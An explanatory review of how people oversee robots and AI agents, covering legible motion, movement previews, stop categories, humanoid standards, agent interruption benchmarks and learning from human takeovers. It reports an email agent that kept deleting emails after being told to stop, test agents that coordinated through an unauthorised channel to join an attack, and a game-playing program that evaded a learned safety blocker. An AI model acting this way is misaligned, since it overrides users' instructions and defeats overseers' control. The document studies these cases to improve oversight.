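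Less effort helps if the software has guessed correctly. Liu and colleagues did not test cases in which it was confident and wrong, and their design could make those cases harder to fix. The joystick normally has 60% of the control, but its share falls to 20% when the software is certain and the arm is close to the inferred goal. The user would then see the mistake clearly but have little power to correct it. If the user and the software can command the same top speed and the user pushes directly away from the wrong box, the combined command is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the arm keeps moving towards that box at 60% of top speed until the joystick input changes the software's guess.

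### Revealing the right thing to people nearby

The most useful thing to reveal depends on what the person has to decide. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor already knows that it is going to the other end, but needs to know which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a two-metre-wide hallway while a wheeled robot repeatedly came towards them. The study compared five control schemes. One sent no deliberate signal, one made the robot's destination clear, and three signalled which side the robot would pass on. Of these three, one picked the side at random and two adapted it to the walker's movements.

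The researchers calculated how closely the person and the robot would pass if both kept their current speed and direction, and noted when this predicted gap rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there. With no signal, this happened on average 0.28 seconds before the closest point. Revealing the destination did no better, at 0.08 seconds. With the passing-side schemes, it happened 1.16 to 1.63 seconds before, and people also changed speed less abruptly. Part of this gain may come from the robot doing more of the avoiding, 18% to 23% under those schemes compared with 14% with no signal.

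In a second study, another 45 people listened to a recorded passage and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. The two adaptive schemes still settled the encounter earlier, 1.78 and 2.35 seconds before the closest point, compared with 0.81 seconds with no signal. But the distracted walkers' ratings of the robot did not differ significantly between schemes. So a signal may help people who don't notice it, and a questionnaire may miss that benefit.

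People can also feel sure of a forecast that is wrong. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026), 210 people watched videos of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and predicted its next action. They were right in about 14% of trials when it gave no signal, 44% when it leaned or gestured, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text on a display. The speech and text announced the action, so their success isn't surprising. The videos may also overstate how well they work, because a real street has noise and bad viewing angles.

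The result without signals is more worrying, because an overseer who is wrongly sure of what the robot will do next has no reason to stop it. People predicted correctly about one time in seven but rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7. When the robot signalled with body movements, their accuracy tripled, but their confidence fell slightly, to 4.2. Confidence was no lower with contradictory signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the body leaned left, than with no signals.

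### Previews of the next movement

A *preview* shows a robot's planned movements before the robot makes them. With the toolkit in *ERUPT* (2025), a user wearing a headset can inspect the whole planned path of a virtual arm before starting the real one. They can walk around the path, check its distance from obstacles and place a virtual obstacle where a person is likely to stand. The user can take as long as they want, but the robot must plan its whole path in advance. A learned policy that keeps choosing new movements from fresh camera images has no complete path to preview.

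PHIL, short for Proactive Human-in-the-Loop, previews that kind of policy while the robot is moving. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, describe how it works:

1. Every half second, the policy predicts the gripper's next 1.5 seconds of movement.
2. A headset draws the prediction in the room as a blue and a red trail, one for each fingertip of the gripper. The trails darken towards the later movements.
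3. If the trails lead to an error, the operator holds down a trigger and steers the arm with a hand controller.
4. Meanwhile the policy keeps predicting what it would have done, and the headset keeps showing this.
5. When the displayed movement looks right again, the operator releases the trigger and the policy resumes control.
6. The software pairs predictions made during the takeover with the 1.5 seconds of movement that the arm actually made from the same position. It labels the prediction "rejected" and the actual movement "preferred".

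An error should first appear in the trails 1.0 to 1.5 seconds before it happens, depending on when the policy last made a prediction. With the reaction times of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds mentioned earlier, the operator has 0.2 to 1.3 seconds to spare. But the policy replaces its prediction every half second, so the arm carries out only the first third of each displayed movement, and the rest can change. An operator may take over to prevent an error that the next prediction would have removed, or may first see an error only half a second before it happens.

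After the session, the training adjusts the policy so that the preferred movement fits it better than the rejected one. The penalty for each pair is

penalty = −log σ(β × (misfit of rejected movement − misfit of preferred movement))

where misfit is the error that imitation learning normally tries to reduce, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the difference counts. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.69 if both movements fit equally well and 0.13 if the rejected one fits worse by 2. The training also goes over the original demonstrations again, to keep the policy from forgetting the task.

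When labelling predictions, the software assumes that the operator rejected every one shown during a takeover except the last one before letting go of the trigger. Someone who holds the trigger a second or two longer than necessary may therefore teach the policy to avoid good movements.

### How much the preview contributes

Jiang and colleagues compared PHIL with HG-DAgger, a standard method that trains the policy to copy what people do during takeovers. Each method had only five episodes of corrections per condition, and the researchers tested each policy 25 times. The tasks were picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. With a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, average success was 44.0% under HG-DAgger and 70.3% under PHIL. With X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model, average success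 on the last three tasks was 57.8% under HG-DAgger and 76.9% under PHIL.

Those comparisons change two things at once, because PHIL had both the preview and the new training method and HG-DAgger had neither. The researchers separated them in further tests of the diffusion policy with the fewest demonstrations. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rates were:

| How people gave the corrections | Copying the corrections (HG-DAgger) | Preferring them to the rejected movements (PHIL) |
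|---|---|---|
| Without a preview | 37% | 31% |
| With a preview | 40% | 54% |
| Two episodes with a preview, three without | 52% | 12% |

The policy scored 16% before any corrections. Adding only the preview gained 3 points and adding only the new training method lost 6, but adding both gained 17. The 17 points can't be divided fairly between the two, since neither achieved much without the other. Each average comes from 100 test runs, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 7 points, and the two separate effects may be due to chance. A lucky or unlucky batch of five correction episodes could also have shifted a whole row.

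The mixed batch complicates the case for PHIL. With this batch, plain copying reached 52%, close to PHIL's 54%, although the operator had worn the headset in only two of the five episodes. PHIL's training method fell to 12%, below the policy's starting point, and it isn't clear why. Corrections collected in practice might well resemble the mixed batch, because an operator will sometimes miss an error in the preview and take over late.

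The preview had a more consistent effect on how the robot moved. A correction that starts after an error includes backing out of it, and a policy that copies such corrections may back out when nothing is wrong. In 120 successful runs, policies trained on corrections made without a preview performed 214 unnecessary recovery movements, compared with 21 for policies trained on corrections made with one. Fewer unnecessary movements should make a robot easier to anticipate, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

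### A robot that names what it is unsure about

Movements and previews show what the machine has decided to do, but they don't reveal that it never learned whether laptops matter. Suppose the owner demonstrates several carries, always keeping the cup level but passing the laptop at distances from 10 to 60 cm. The owner may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on the coffee. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) extends the noisily rational model to cover this. How strongly a feature shapes a demonstration depends on how much it matters to the person multiplied by how much attention they paid to it. If either is zero, the feature has no effect, so the demonstrations look the same whether the owner didn't care about the laptop or didn't pay attention to it.

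Merker and colleagues' software compares how much each feature varies across demonstrations with how much it varied in simulations where the demonstrator did or didn't attend to it. If the distance to the laptop varies more like it did when the simulated demonstrator wasn't attending to it, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle this feature and asks for more demonstrations. The software then uses the new demonstrations mainly for that feature and the old ones for everything else.

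Twelve people tested the idea by guiding a real robot arm that carried a mug. Each gave extra demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the arm do the task badly, and after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about. The researchers scored the learned goal from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the arm.

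Most of this small gain seems to depend on how the software weighted the demonstrations. When it treated old and new demonstrations alike, the score fell by 0.017 even after the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The weighting makes sense only if the software has information about what the person was attending to, and the robot's request supplies it. After the request, people mostly reported emphasising the named feature, whereas those who had only watched the arm often picked the wrong one.

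The explanations did not reduce workload significantly, and people did not clearly prefer them. Five participants liked the explanation best, five liked watching the arm and two liked having no guidance. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature. A robot that detected the feature itself would sometimes ask about the wrong one, and the study did not test what people would then teach it.

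### Screens, voices and how much to reveal

A display can also report the software's guess directly. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, gave 25 people a joystick and an arm that inferred which object they wanted. In one task they put groceries on shelves, and in the other they sorted recycling from a cluttered table. The inference software stayed the same throughout, and only the feedback changed:

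- a tablet that drew a box around the object the robot thought they wanted
- a tablet that drew boxes around all the candidates, with a confidence score for each
- a voice that named the object whenever the robot's guess changed
- a voice that read out every candidate with a confidence above 40%
- no feedback

All four displays increased the share of time in which the robot's guess was right and reduced how often the guess switched, with no significant differences among them. Since the software was identical, people must have steered differently once they knew what it had inferred. Belsare and colleagues use the number of switches as their measure of corrections, but this is indirect because it counts changes in the robot's guess, not the times a person stepped in.

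Trust differed significantly from the no-feedback condition in only one of eight comparisons, when the single box raised it from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7 in the recycling task. In that cluttered task, 48% of participants preferred the single box, while 52% preferred all the boxes and scores when stacking shelves. At the end of the study, participants rated the screen above the voice for both understanding and trust. Speech had done very well in the Spot videos, but those viewers had nothing else to do, whereas someone steering an arm has to listen to a list of percentages while the arm keeps moving.

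### Whether a clearer display prevents errors

If clearer displays make machines safer, people should catch more harmful errors with a display than without one. None of these studies counted that.

| Study | What it mainly measured | Closest it came to measuring harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa | How soon people inferred the goal | Nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | Understanding, effort and time | Nothing |
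| Goyal and colleagues | Smoothness of walking, ratings and workload | How early a comfortable gap was assured |
| Cohen and colleagues | Prediction, confidence and trust | Wrong predictions, but only of videos |
| Jiang and colleagues | Task success after training | Failed tasks, most of them probably harmless |
| Merker and colleagues | Accuracy of the learned goal, workload and preference | Paths scored partly on distance from people and laptops |
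| Belsare and colleagues | Accuracy of the inferred goal, trust and preference | Time spent with the wrong goal |

Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), reports better performance in a physical collaboration task, along with more trust and comfort. Trust is a poor proxy for safety because it helps only when the machine is trustworthy. A person who trusts a display may also stop watching the robot, which researchers call over-reliance.

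The hallway study comes closest to measuring physical risk, but its robot moved at 0.33 metres per second and nobody was supervising it. Belsare and colleagues offer the best evidence that an overseer can use a display to correct a machine. Their robot often guessed wrong, the display accurately showed the wrong guess, and people steered until it changed. A preview would hinder correction if it showed the cup passing clear of the laptop just before the policy switched to a different motion. To find out which happens more often, an experiment would have to present the same robot errors to people with and without the display, then count the errors they failed to stop and the times they intervened unnecessarily.

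## Building a stop that works

An overseer who sees the cup heading for the laptop needs a stop that acts in time and leaves the arm somewhere safe. They also need to know how to use it. In 1981 a robot arm crushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, after he climbed over its safety fence. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), Urada's colleagues didn't know that opening the fence would cut the robot's power, and could only watch until someone managed to turn it off.

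### Three ways to stop an arm

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from a Danish maker of robot arms, describes how they affect an arm's movement:

| Category | Movement | Motor power | Likely effect on the coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path | Off at once | The cup may swing sideways and tip |
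| 1 | The motors brake the arm along its planned path | Off once the arm is still | The cup stays on its path but travels further |
| 2 | The motors brake the arm and then hold it | Stays on | The cup hangs in the air, and the arm can resume quickly |

The red emergency button on Universal Robots' arms triggers a category 1 stop, according to the company's *Safety FAQ*. Category 2 is for routine stops, such as when a scanner detects someone walking into the work area. The emergency button on one of ABB's arms defaults to category 0, according to a manual for that arm. *Stop Categories*, a guide to the standards, says that an emergency stop may not use category 2. Category 2 leaves the power on, so a fault could set the arm moving again.

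### Why the stop bypasses the policy

According to Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, every robot system needs an emergency stop that is independent of its sensor-triggered protective stop. In ABB's design, the emergency stop overrides all other controls and stays active until someone resets it by hand.

When a robot's policy is learned, engineers have more reasons to keep the stop separate from it. If the kitchen arm's network puts a cup over a laptop because it has never learned about laptops, it may also not have learned what a raised hand means. Retraining changes the network, so a spoken "stop" that worked last month may fail after an update. A learned policy can also come to avoid being stopped, a problem that needs its own remedies.

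Engineers connect the stop button to a circuit that acts on the motors whatever the policy outputs. Universal Robots uses two channels that monitor each other, so a single fault can't disable the stop. If each channel fails once in 1,000 presses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million presses. The real failure rate would be higher, because coffee spilled into the control box, for example, could disable both at once.

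Even a reliable emergency stop button is only a backup. The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* explains that safety rules don't count it as a primary way to reduce risk. Limits on speed and force, and barriers that keep people away from fast machines, have to provide most of the protection, because they don't depend on anyone noticing an error.

### How far the arm travels before it stops

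From the moment an error becomes visible, the arm covers this distance before it comes to rest:

distance = speed × (human delay + machine delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

The human delay is the time a person takes to see the error, decide and press the button. The machine delay runs from the press until the brakes take hold. The arm keeps its full speed during both delays. Braking is the speed the arm loses per second, so the arm takes speed ÷ braking seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is half its original speed. Multiplying the stopping time by the average speed gives the last term, the distance the arm travels while braking.

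At 1 m/s, with a human delay of 0.8 s, a machine delay of 0.2 s and braking of 5 m/s²,

1 × (0.8 + 0.2) + 1² ÷ (2 × 5) = 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 m

By then the cup has crossed the laptop and gone well past it. The person's delay accounts for 0.8 m of the distance and the brakes for only 0.1 m. Changing one thing at a time gives:

| Change | What it shortens | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Double the braking to 10 m/s² | Braking distance | 1.05 m |
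| Wire the button more directly, halving the machine delay | Machine delay | 1.00 m |
| Keep a hand on the control, halving the human delay | Human delay | 0.70 m |
| Let a scanner trigger the stop | Human delay, which drops to zero | 0.30 m |
| Halve the speed to 0.5 m/s | Both delay distances and the braking distance | 0.53 m |
| Cut the speed to 0.25 m/s | Both delay distances and the braking distance | 0.26 m |

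Stronger brakes shorten the stopping distance by 5 cm but make a spill more likely. The surface of the coffee tilts about 27 degrees under steady braking at 5 m/s² and about 46 degrees at 10 m/s². Driverless cars have a similar problem, because a sudden stop can injure the people inside.

Slowing the robot down helps more than any other change that still relies on a person to stop it. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, gives a limit of 250 mm/s in its technical manual for a robot that somebody is programming from within its reach. A scanner removes the human delay, but it detects only what its designers planned for, such as a person crossing a line on the floor, and wouldn't react to a laptop left on the counter.

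A *three-position enabling device* shortens the human delay by keeping the person's hand on the control. The robot moves only while the person holds a switch halfway in. It stops if they let go or squeeze hard, the two ways a startled person's hand might react. Because somebody must hold the switch the whole time, the device suits teaching a robot arm better than everyday use.

With a preview, people can start reacting sooner, though they take just as long to react. If the trails in a headset show the error one second ahead, the metre that the arm travels while the person reacts comes before the trouble spot, and the arm overshoots by only 10 cm. In 2026, researchers at Oklahoma State University are trying another approach, reading error signals from the brain, which might trigger the stop before the person's hand moves. The person would still have to notice the error, though, and a false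 reading would stop the arm unnecessarily.

The 0.8 s is also optimistic for a kitchen, since it applies only if the person is watching. Two seconds looking at a phone would add 2 m.

### Machines that fall when the power goes

A robot arm bolted to a counter can lose power and stay where it is if it has good brakes. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stand, so neither cutting its power nor freezing its joints is a safe way to stop it.

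*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of a study group at IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The group collected data on more than 160 humanoid models and found an average height of 163 cm and weight of 66 kg. Nearly all have hard shells. After a serious failure, a humanoid will probably tumble or slump, and it could trap a pet, a toddler or an older person underneath. Most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable without power. The group considers stability the main bottleneck and the area that most urgently needs performance measures and safety tests.

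A rough calculation shows how dangerous a fall could be. If a humanoid of average height tips over like a uniform rod pivoting at its feet, its head reaches the floor at

√(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 m/s

or about 25 km/h, whatever it weighs. If it first crouches to 0.8 m, the speed drops to about 4.9 m/s and the energy of the fall halves, from roughly 530 to 260 joules.

In a *controlled descent*, the robot stays powered while it kneels, squats or sits, and cuts the power only when it has little distance left to fall. This resembles a category 1 stop with a much longer braking phase. It requires working balance software, joints and batteries, but a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop. The robot therefore needs a fallback for when it can't descend properly, and people need to know how far away to stand.

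In 2025 Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told a trade conference that the industry lacked even a basic red-button stop. Tech Briefs (2025) also quotes Wise as saying that no humanoid was yet safe enough to share a space with people, even if the robot and the people didn't handle the same objects.

An international standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, is being developed. The project won approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, who aim to publish in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The experts struggled to agree on what counts as a humanoid because designs vary in their arms, legs and wheels, so they chose to cover any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay upright and may fall without power, including four-legged and self-balancing machines.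 The standard may still not cover humanoids sold for home use.

Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that China's first six national standards for humanoids will take effect sooner, on 1 April 2027. The standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, which would cut the stopping distance in the earlier example to 0.53 m. They also require the robot to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. At 1 m/s, waiting for the next calculation would add at most 2 cm to the stopping distance.

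Research may not fill the gap before then. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, while fewer dealt with standards. It also found that key standards lag behind the technology.

### Actions that are dangerous to leave half done

If the kitchen arm freezes while pouring coffee, the coffee keeps flowing. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that physical actions are not "atomic", a programmer's word for operations that either happen completely or don't happen at all. Gill-Lakhowal wants automation teams to define *approved exit states*, the conditions in which a machine may end when somebody withdraws its permission to act. For the kitchen arm they might look like this:

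| What the arm is doing | What freezing would leave | Possible exit state |
|---|---|---|
| Closing its gripper on the cup | A cup balanced on its edge | Gripper open, arm withdrawn |
| Carrying the cup over bare counter | A full cup in mid-air | Cup on the nearest clear spot |
| Carrying the cup over the laptop | A full cup above the laptop | Cup back on the side it came from |
| Pouring | Coffee running onto the counter | Pot upright and on its stand |

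An exit takes time, so it can't replace the emergency stop. If the gripper has caught somebody's fingers, the arm should not first look for a place to put the cup. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard, because a machine can lose permission to make a movement that is still safe. A person at the counter might therefore need two controls, one for "finish safely and stop" and one for "stop now". The exit should preferably be a fixed routine with a time limit, since the policy may be what went wrong.

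Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the machine's behaviour with the approved plan. Engineers who choose the moments themselves will tend to pick the phases they have already thought about. But random testing needs many trials. If a dangerous phase takes up 2% of the task, the probability that ten random stops all miss it is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Bringing that below 5% takes about 150 stops, so it makes sense to test the known danger points deliberately as well. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors, which is the machine delay in the stopping-distance formula.

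### What the rules require

The main safety standard for industrial robot arms, ISO 10218-1, got its first major revision since 2011 in February 2025. By Universal Robots' account, the new edition names 15 safety functions with criteria that engineers can test, up from four. Several of its requirements concern stopping and control:

- Every robot needs a three-position enabling device. For arms that limit their own force, this used to be optional.
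- Only one source at a time may command motion. While somebody holds the handheld control, no outside software can start the arm.
- A safety-rated lock must prevent an unintended start or restart.
- Makers must assess whether a cyberattack could make the robot dangerous.

The standard applies to new products, so older arms can stay in use under the old edition. It covers only the bare arm, so an arm that meets it could still carry a full cup too fast. A companion standard, ISO 10218-2, covers the finished installation, including the gripper and whatever it holds.

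The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two of its rules for learning machines. The first requires a machine whose behaviour changes through machine learning to stay within defined safety limits. An arm that learns from pushes could therefore go on learning, provided that nothing it learned could raise its speed or force above those limits. The second requires an outside body to assess any machine learning that performs a safety function, which gives makers a practical reason to keep learning out of the stop.

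Under a 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, machines with AI components need to meet only the safety rules for their own sector. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* presents this as a way to avoid duplicate requirements. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece, objects that it leaves a gap, because the Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. The gap mostly concerns how makers build and document a learned component, such as how they manage its training data. The limits on changing behaviour and the outside assessment still apply from January 2027.

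### Software agents that users interrupt

A software agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser or an email account to carry out a task in many steps. It can keep acting on an outdated request even though it has no physical momentum.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks on a shopping site, a forum, a map, a code-sharing site and a shop's management pages. The researchers rewrote each request so that the user first gave an incomplete, mistaken or overloaded version, then corrected it partway through by adding, revising or retracting something. By default, the correction arrived after 60% of the steps the agent had needed to work through the first version.

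With one added message, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 38%. The three models with downloadable weights completed between about 22% and 30%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message. With the message, each model failed between one and five tasks that it had completed without it.

Zou and colleagues also sent up to three messages of mixed types, each with information that the task required:

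| Tasks completed | No message | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 21% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 15% | 33% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 19% | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3 | 4% | 12% | 19% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3% | 12% | 13% | 14% |

The rates rise because the agents were getting more of the request, so the rise isn't evidence that interruptions help. Measuring how much interruptions hurt would require a comparison with agents that had the full, correct request from the start, but the comparison runs had only the first version. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

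In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added a starting point. The agent reported times from the old starting point, which was still in the map's "From" box. An agent can similarly acknowledge a message without changing what it is doing. None of the benchmark's messages told an agent to stop, so a high score wouldn't prove that an agent can be stopped.

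### A command and a switch

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, asked an email agent built with the program OpenClaw to suggest what to delete or archive from an overfull inbox. The agent was supposed to wait for approval but started deleting emails. Yue used a phone to order it to stop, but it kept deleting emails until Yue ran to the computer hosting it, TechCrunch reported. Yue thought the inbox was so large that the software had compressed its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to wait.

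A typed "stop" is a command that reaches the model as more text, and the model may lose it, misread it or get to it only after finishing a batch of work. A switch works from outside the model by ending the process or withdrawing its access to the email account. Yue had a switch, but it was in another place. At five deletions a second, a person who needs a minute to reach the computer loses 300 emails. A limit of one deletion every two seconds would reduce that to 30, just as a lower speed shortens a robot arm's stopping distance. If the model moved emails to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, even those 30 would be easy to restore.

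Ending one process may not end an agent's work, because the agent may have started other programs, scheduled a job or passed part of the task to another agent. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing. It recommends running the drill on whole teams of agents. In a July 2026 security test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company's systems. OpenAI said these were research systems with reduced safeguards.

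Software needs exit states too. If a switch cuts off an agent halfway through moving files between two folders, some files may exist in both and others in neither. The surrounding software should be able to finish or reverse the current step without calling the model.

### A short acceptance test

A buyer could ask for these checks before using a robot or an agent, and repeat them after any change to the policy, the tools or the load:

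1. Trigger the stop at random moments, at full speed and with the heaviest or fullest load. Measure the distance travelled, or count the actions completed, after the trigger.
2. Repeat this with the policy crashed, the network disconnected and the policy still sending commands to move.
3. Compare where the machine ends up with the approved exit state. For a humanoid, include a loss of power while it is walking.
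4. Check that nothing restarts until a person resets it. For an agent, try its old passwords and look for programs it left running.
5. Ask somebody who has never used the machine to stop it, without warning them when the error will come, and time them from the moment the error becomes visible.

The number of trials needed depends on the reliability claimed. The kitchen example assumed that the arm yields 99% of the time. Engineers need 299 random stops without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If one fails, they have to find the cause, repair it and start counting again.

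## Training on takeovers

Stopping the arm protects the laptop but doesn't change the policy, so the arm will take the same path tomorrow. If the person instead takes over and steers the cup around the laptop, the software records how to get out of a bad position. Training on such recordings repairs a weakness of imitation learning that extra demonstrations fix only slowly.

### Why copying demonstrations goes wrong

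Suppose the arm's policy copies its demonstrations well, picking a wrong movement on only 1% of steps. One wrong movement can put the cup a few centimetres off every path the demonstrators took. The network has no examples from there, including any of how to get back, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong too, and the cup drifts further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case. Count each bad step as a cost of 1. If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations its demonstrators met, then over T steps it costs at most T²ε more than they did. The square appears because an error can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps after it. With 1% error and 100 steps,

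100² × 0.01 = 100

so every step might go wrong. Most tasks are more forgiving than that. But Ross and colleagues also cite a case in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, then has to run on its own predictions. By their formula, 1% error over 100 steps leads to about 29 mistakes.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
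2. Let it run, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask an expert what they would have done in each situation.
4. Add the answers to the demonstrations, train on everything, and return to step 2.

The policy now learns from situations that its own errors create. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most uTε, plus a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task, T. The error rate in the policy's own situations is ε, and u is the most that one wrong movement can add to the cost if the expert then finishes the task. If the expert can recover immediately, u is 1, so with T = 100 and ε = 0.01 the main term is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1.

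If nobody can undo the error, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is no better than for plain copying. Training on corrections should therefore help most with errors that an expert can still undo, such as a cup drifting 5 cm, rather than coffee spilling on the keyboard.

### Letting the person choose the moment

DAgger requires a person to show the correct action in every situation the policy reaches, which is awkward with a real robot. The owner would have to steer as if they were in control while the half-trained policy moved the arm somewhere else. DAgger also has a mixed version, in which a weighted random choice at every step determines whether the motors follow the person or the policy.

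*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why this produces bad answers. People steer by feeling how a machine responds. When the response is missing or comes and goes, the controls seem to lag, and people overcorrect. Pilots who overcorrect can make an aircraft oscillate.

In their own method, human-gated DAgger, the policy runs until the person sees it heading for trouble. The person then takes over, keeps sole control until the machine is safe, and hands control back. The software adds only the person's actions during takeovers to the training data.

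Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. After training, the policy that only copied demonstrations left the road six times and had one collision. The policy trained with DAgger left the road once and had one collision, while the one trained with HG-DAgger stayed on the road and had no collisions. They caution that they collected too little driving data to draw strong statistical conclusions from these differences.

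They also used the takeovers to find out where the policy was unreliable. They trained several networks, measured how much the networks disagreed whenever a person took over, and set a threshold from those measurements. In simulation, the trained policy collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold. But the method assumes a person who can recognise danger and react quickly, so Kelly and colleagues rule it out for tasks where nobody can.

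### What the software can learn from one takeover

Suppose the owner watches the arm carry a cup for six seconds, takes over as it nears the laptop, steers for two seconds and lets go. HG-DAgger trains the arm to copy the two seconds of steering, on the assumption that the owner steered well. It doesn't use the other six seconds.

The decision to intervene is also informative. *RLIF* (2023) describes a reinforcement learning method that gives the policy a negative reward when somebody takes over, so the policy learns to avoid whatever led to the takeover. The method needs no separate score for the task and relies less on a skilled person. An owner who can see that the cup is in the wrong place can still teach the arm something, even if they steer clumsily. However, RLIF trains a policy to avoid takeovers, whereas a *safely interruptible* learner comes neither to avoid nor to seek interruption.

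The six seconds in which the expert did not intervene also provide information. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that uses it, called Expert Intervention Learning. The software treats every movement the expert allowed as good enough, the situation at the moment of a takeover as bad, and the expert's steering as a nearly ideal way back. It then adjusts its estimates of how good each movement is until they fit these judgements. On a driving task, it learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert control, or a few hundred samples. Providing the extra information takes no extra effort from the expert, but the information is reliable only while the expert is paying attention.

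HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses the whole episode for reinforcement learning. It stores the robot's and the person's steps together, keeps a second copy of the person's steps with the original demonstrations, and trains on both stores. The robot earns a reward only for completing the task, and the software estimates which movements tend to lead to completion. The policy doesn't have to copy a clumsy correction, so it can become better at the task than the person correcting it. The method also makes few assumptions about why the person stepped in.

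Results for HIL-SERL vary widely between laboratories. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that HIL-SERL averaged 83.67% success on five tasks, but people controlled the robot for 54.03% of the training steps. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that HIL-SERL succeeded in 98% of trials at pressing a bell, 36% at pushing a ball and 16% at moving a sandbag, compared with 64%, 26% and 12% for HG-DAgger. Both papers promote a rival method, and the results depend on how long each robot trained.

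Like PHIL, the system that previews movements in a headset, OHP-RL trains the policy to prefer the person's movements during a takeover to the ones it proposed itself. It also adjusts how much each comparison counts:

weight = σ(estimated value of the person's movement − estimated value of the policy's current movement)

The weight is about 0.88 if the person's movement is better by 2, and about 0.12 if the policy has since improved so much that its own movement is better by 2. The sandbag results show why this might help. When Mo and colleagues had people steer the robot only away from danger instead of towards the goal, success fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL and from 66% to 30% with a method that imitates the corrections more directly.

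### Training software to do the vetoing

All these methods need somebody to watch the robot, often for hours. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to have software do the watching instead. A person oversaw a program for the first 4.5 hours of its training on an Atari game and vetoed any action that was about to cause a "catastrophe", which the researchers had defined for that game. The researchers then trained a second network, the *blocker*, to copy the vetoes, and used it to oversee the program for another 12 to 24 hours.

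The blocker prevented every catastrophe in two of the three games. In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it meant shooting one's own barriers. The programs still learned to play both games well. Without oversight, they caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

In the third game, Road Runner, losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but a player who dies at the right moment can repeat that level and score more points than on the next one. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. That position looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight.

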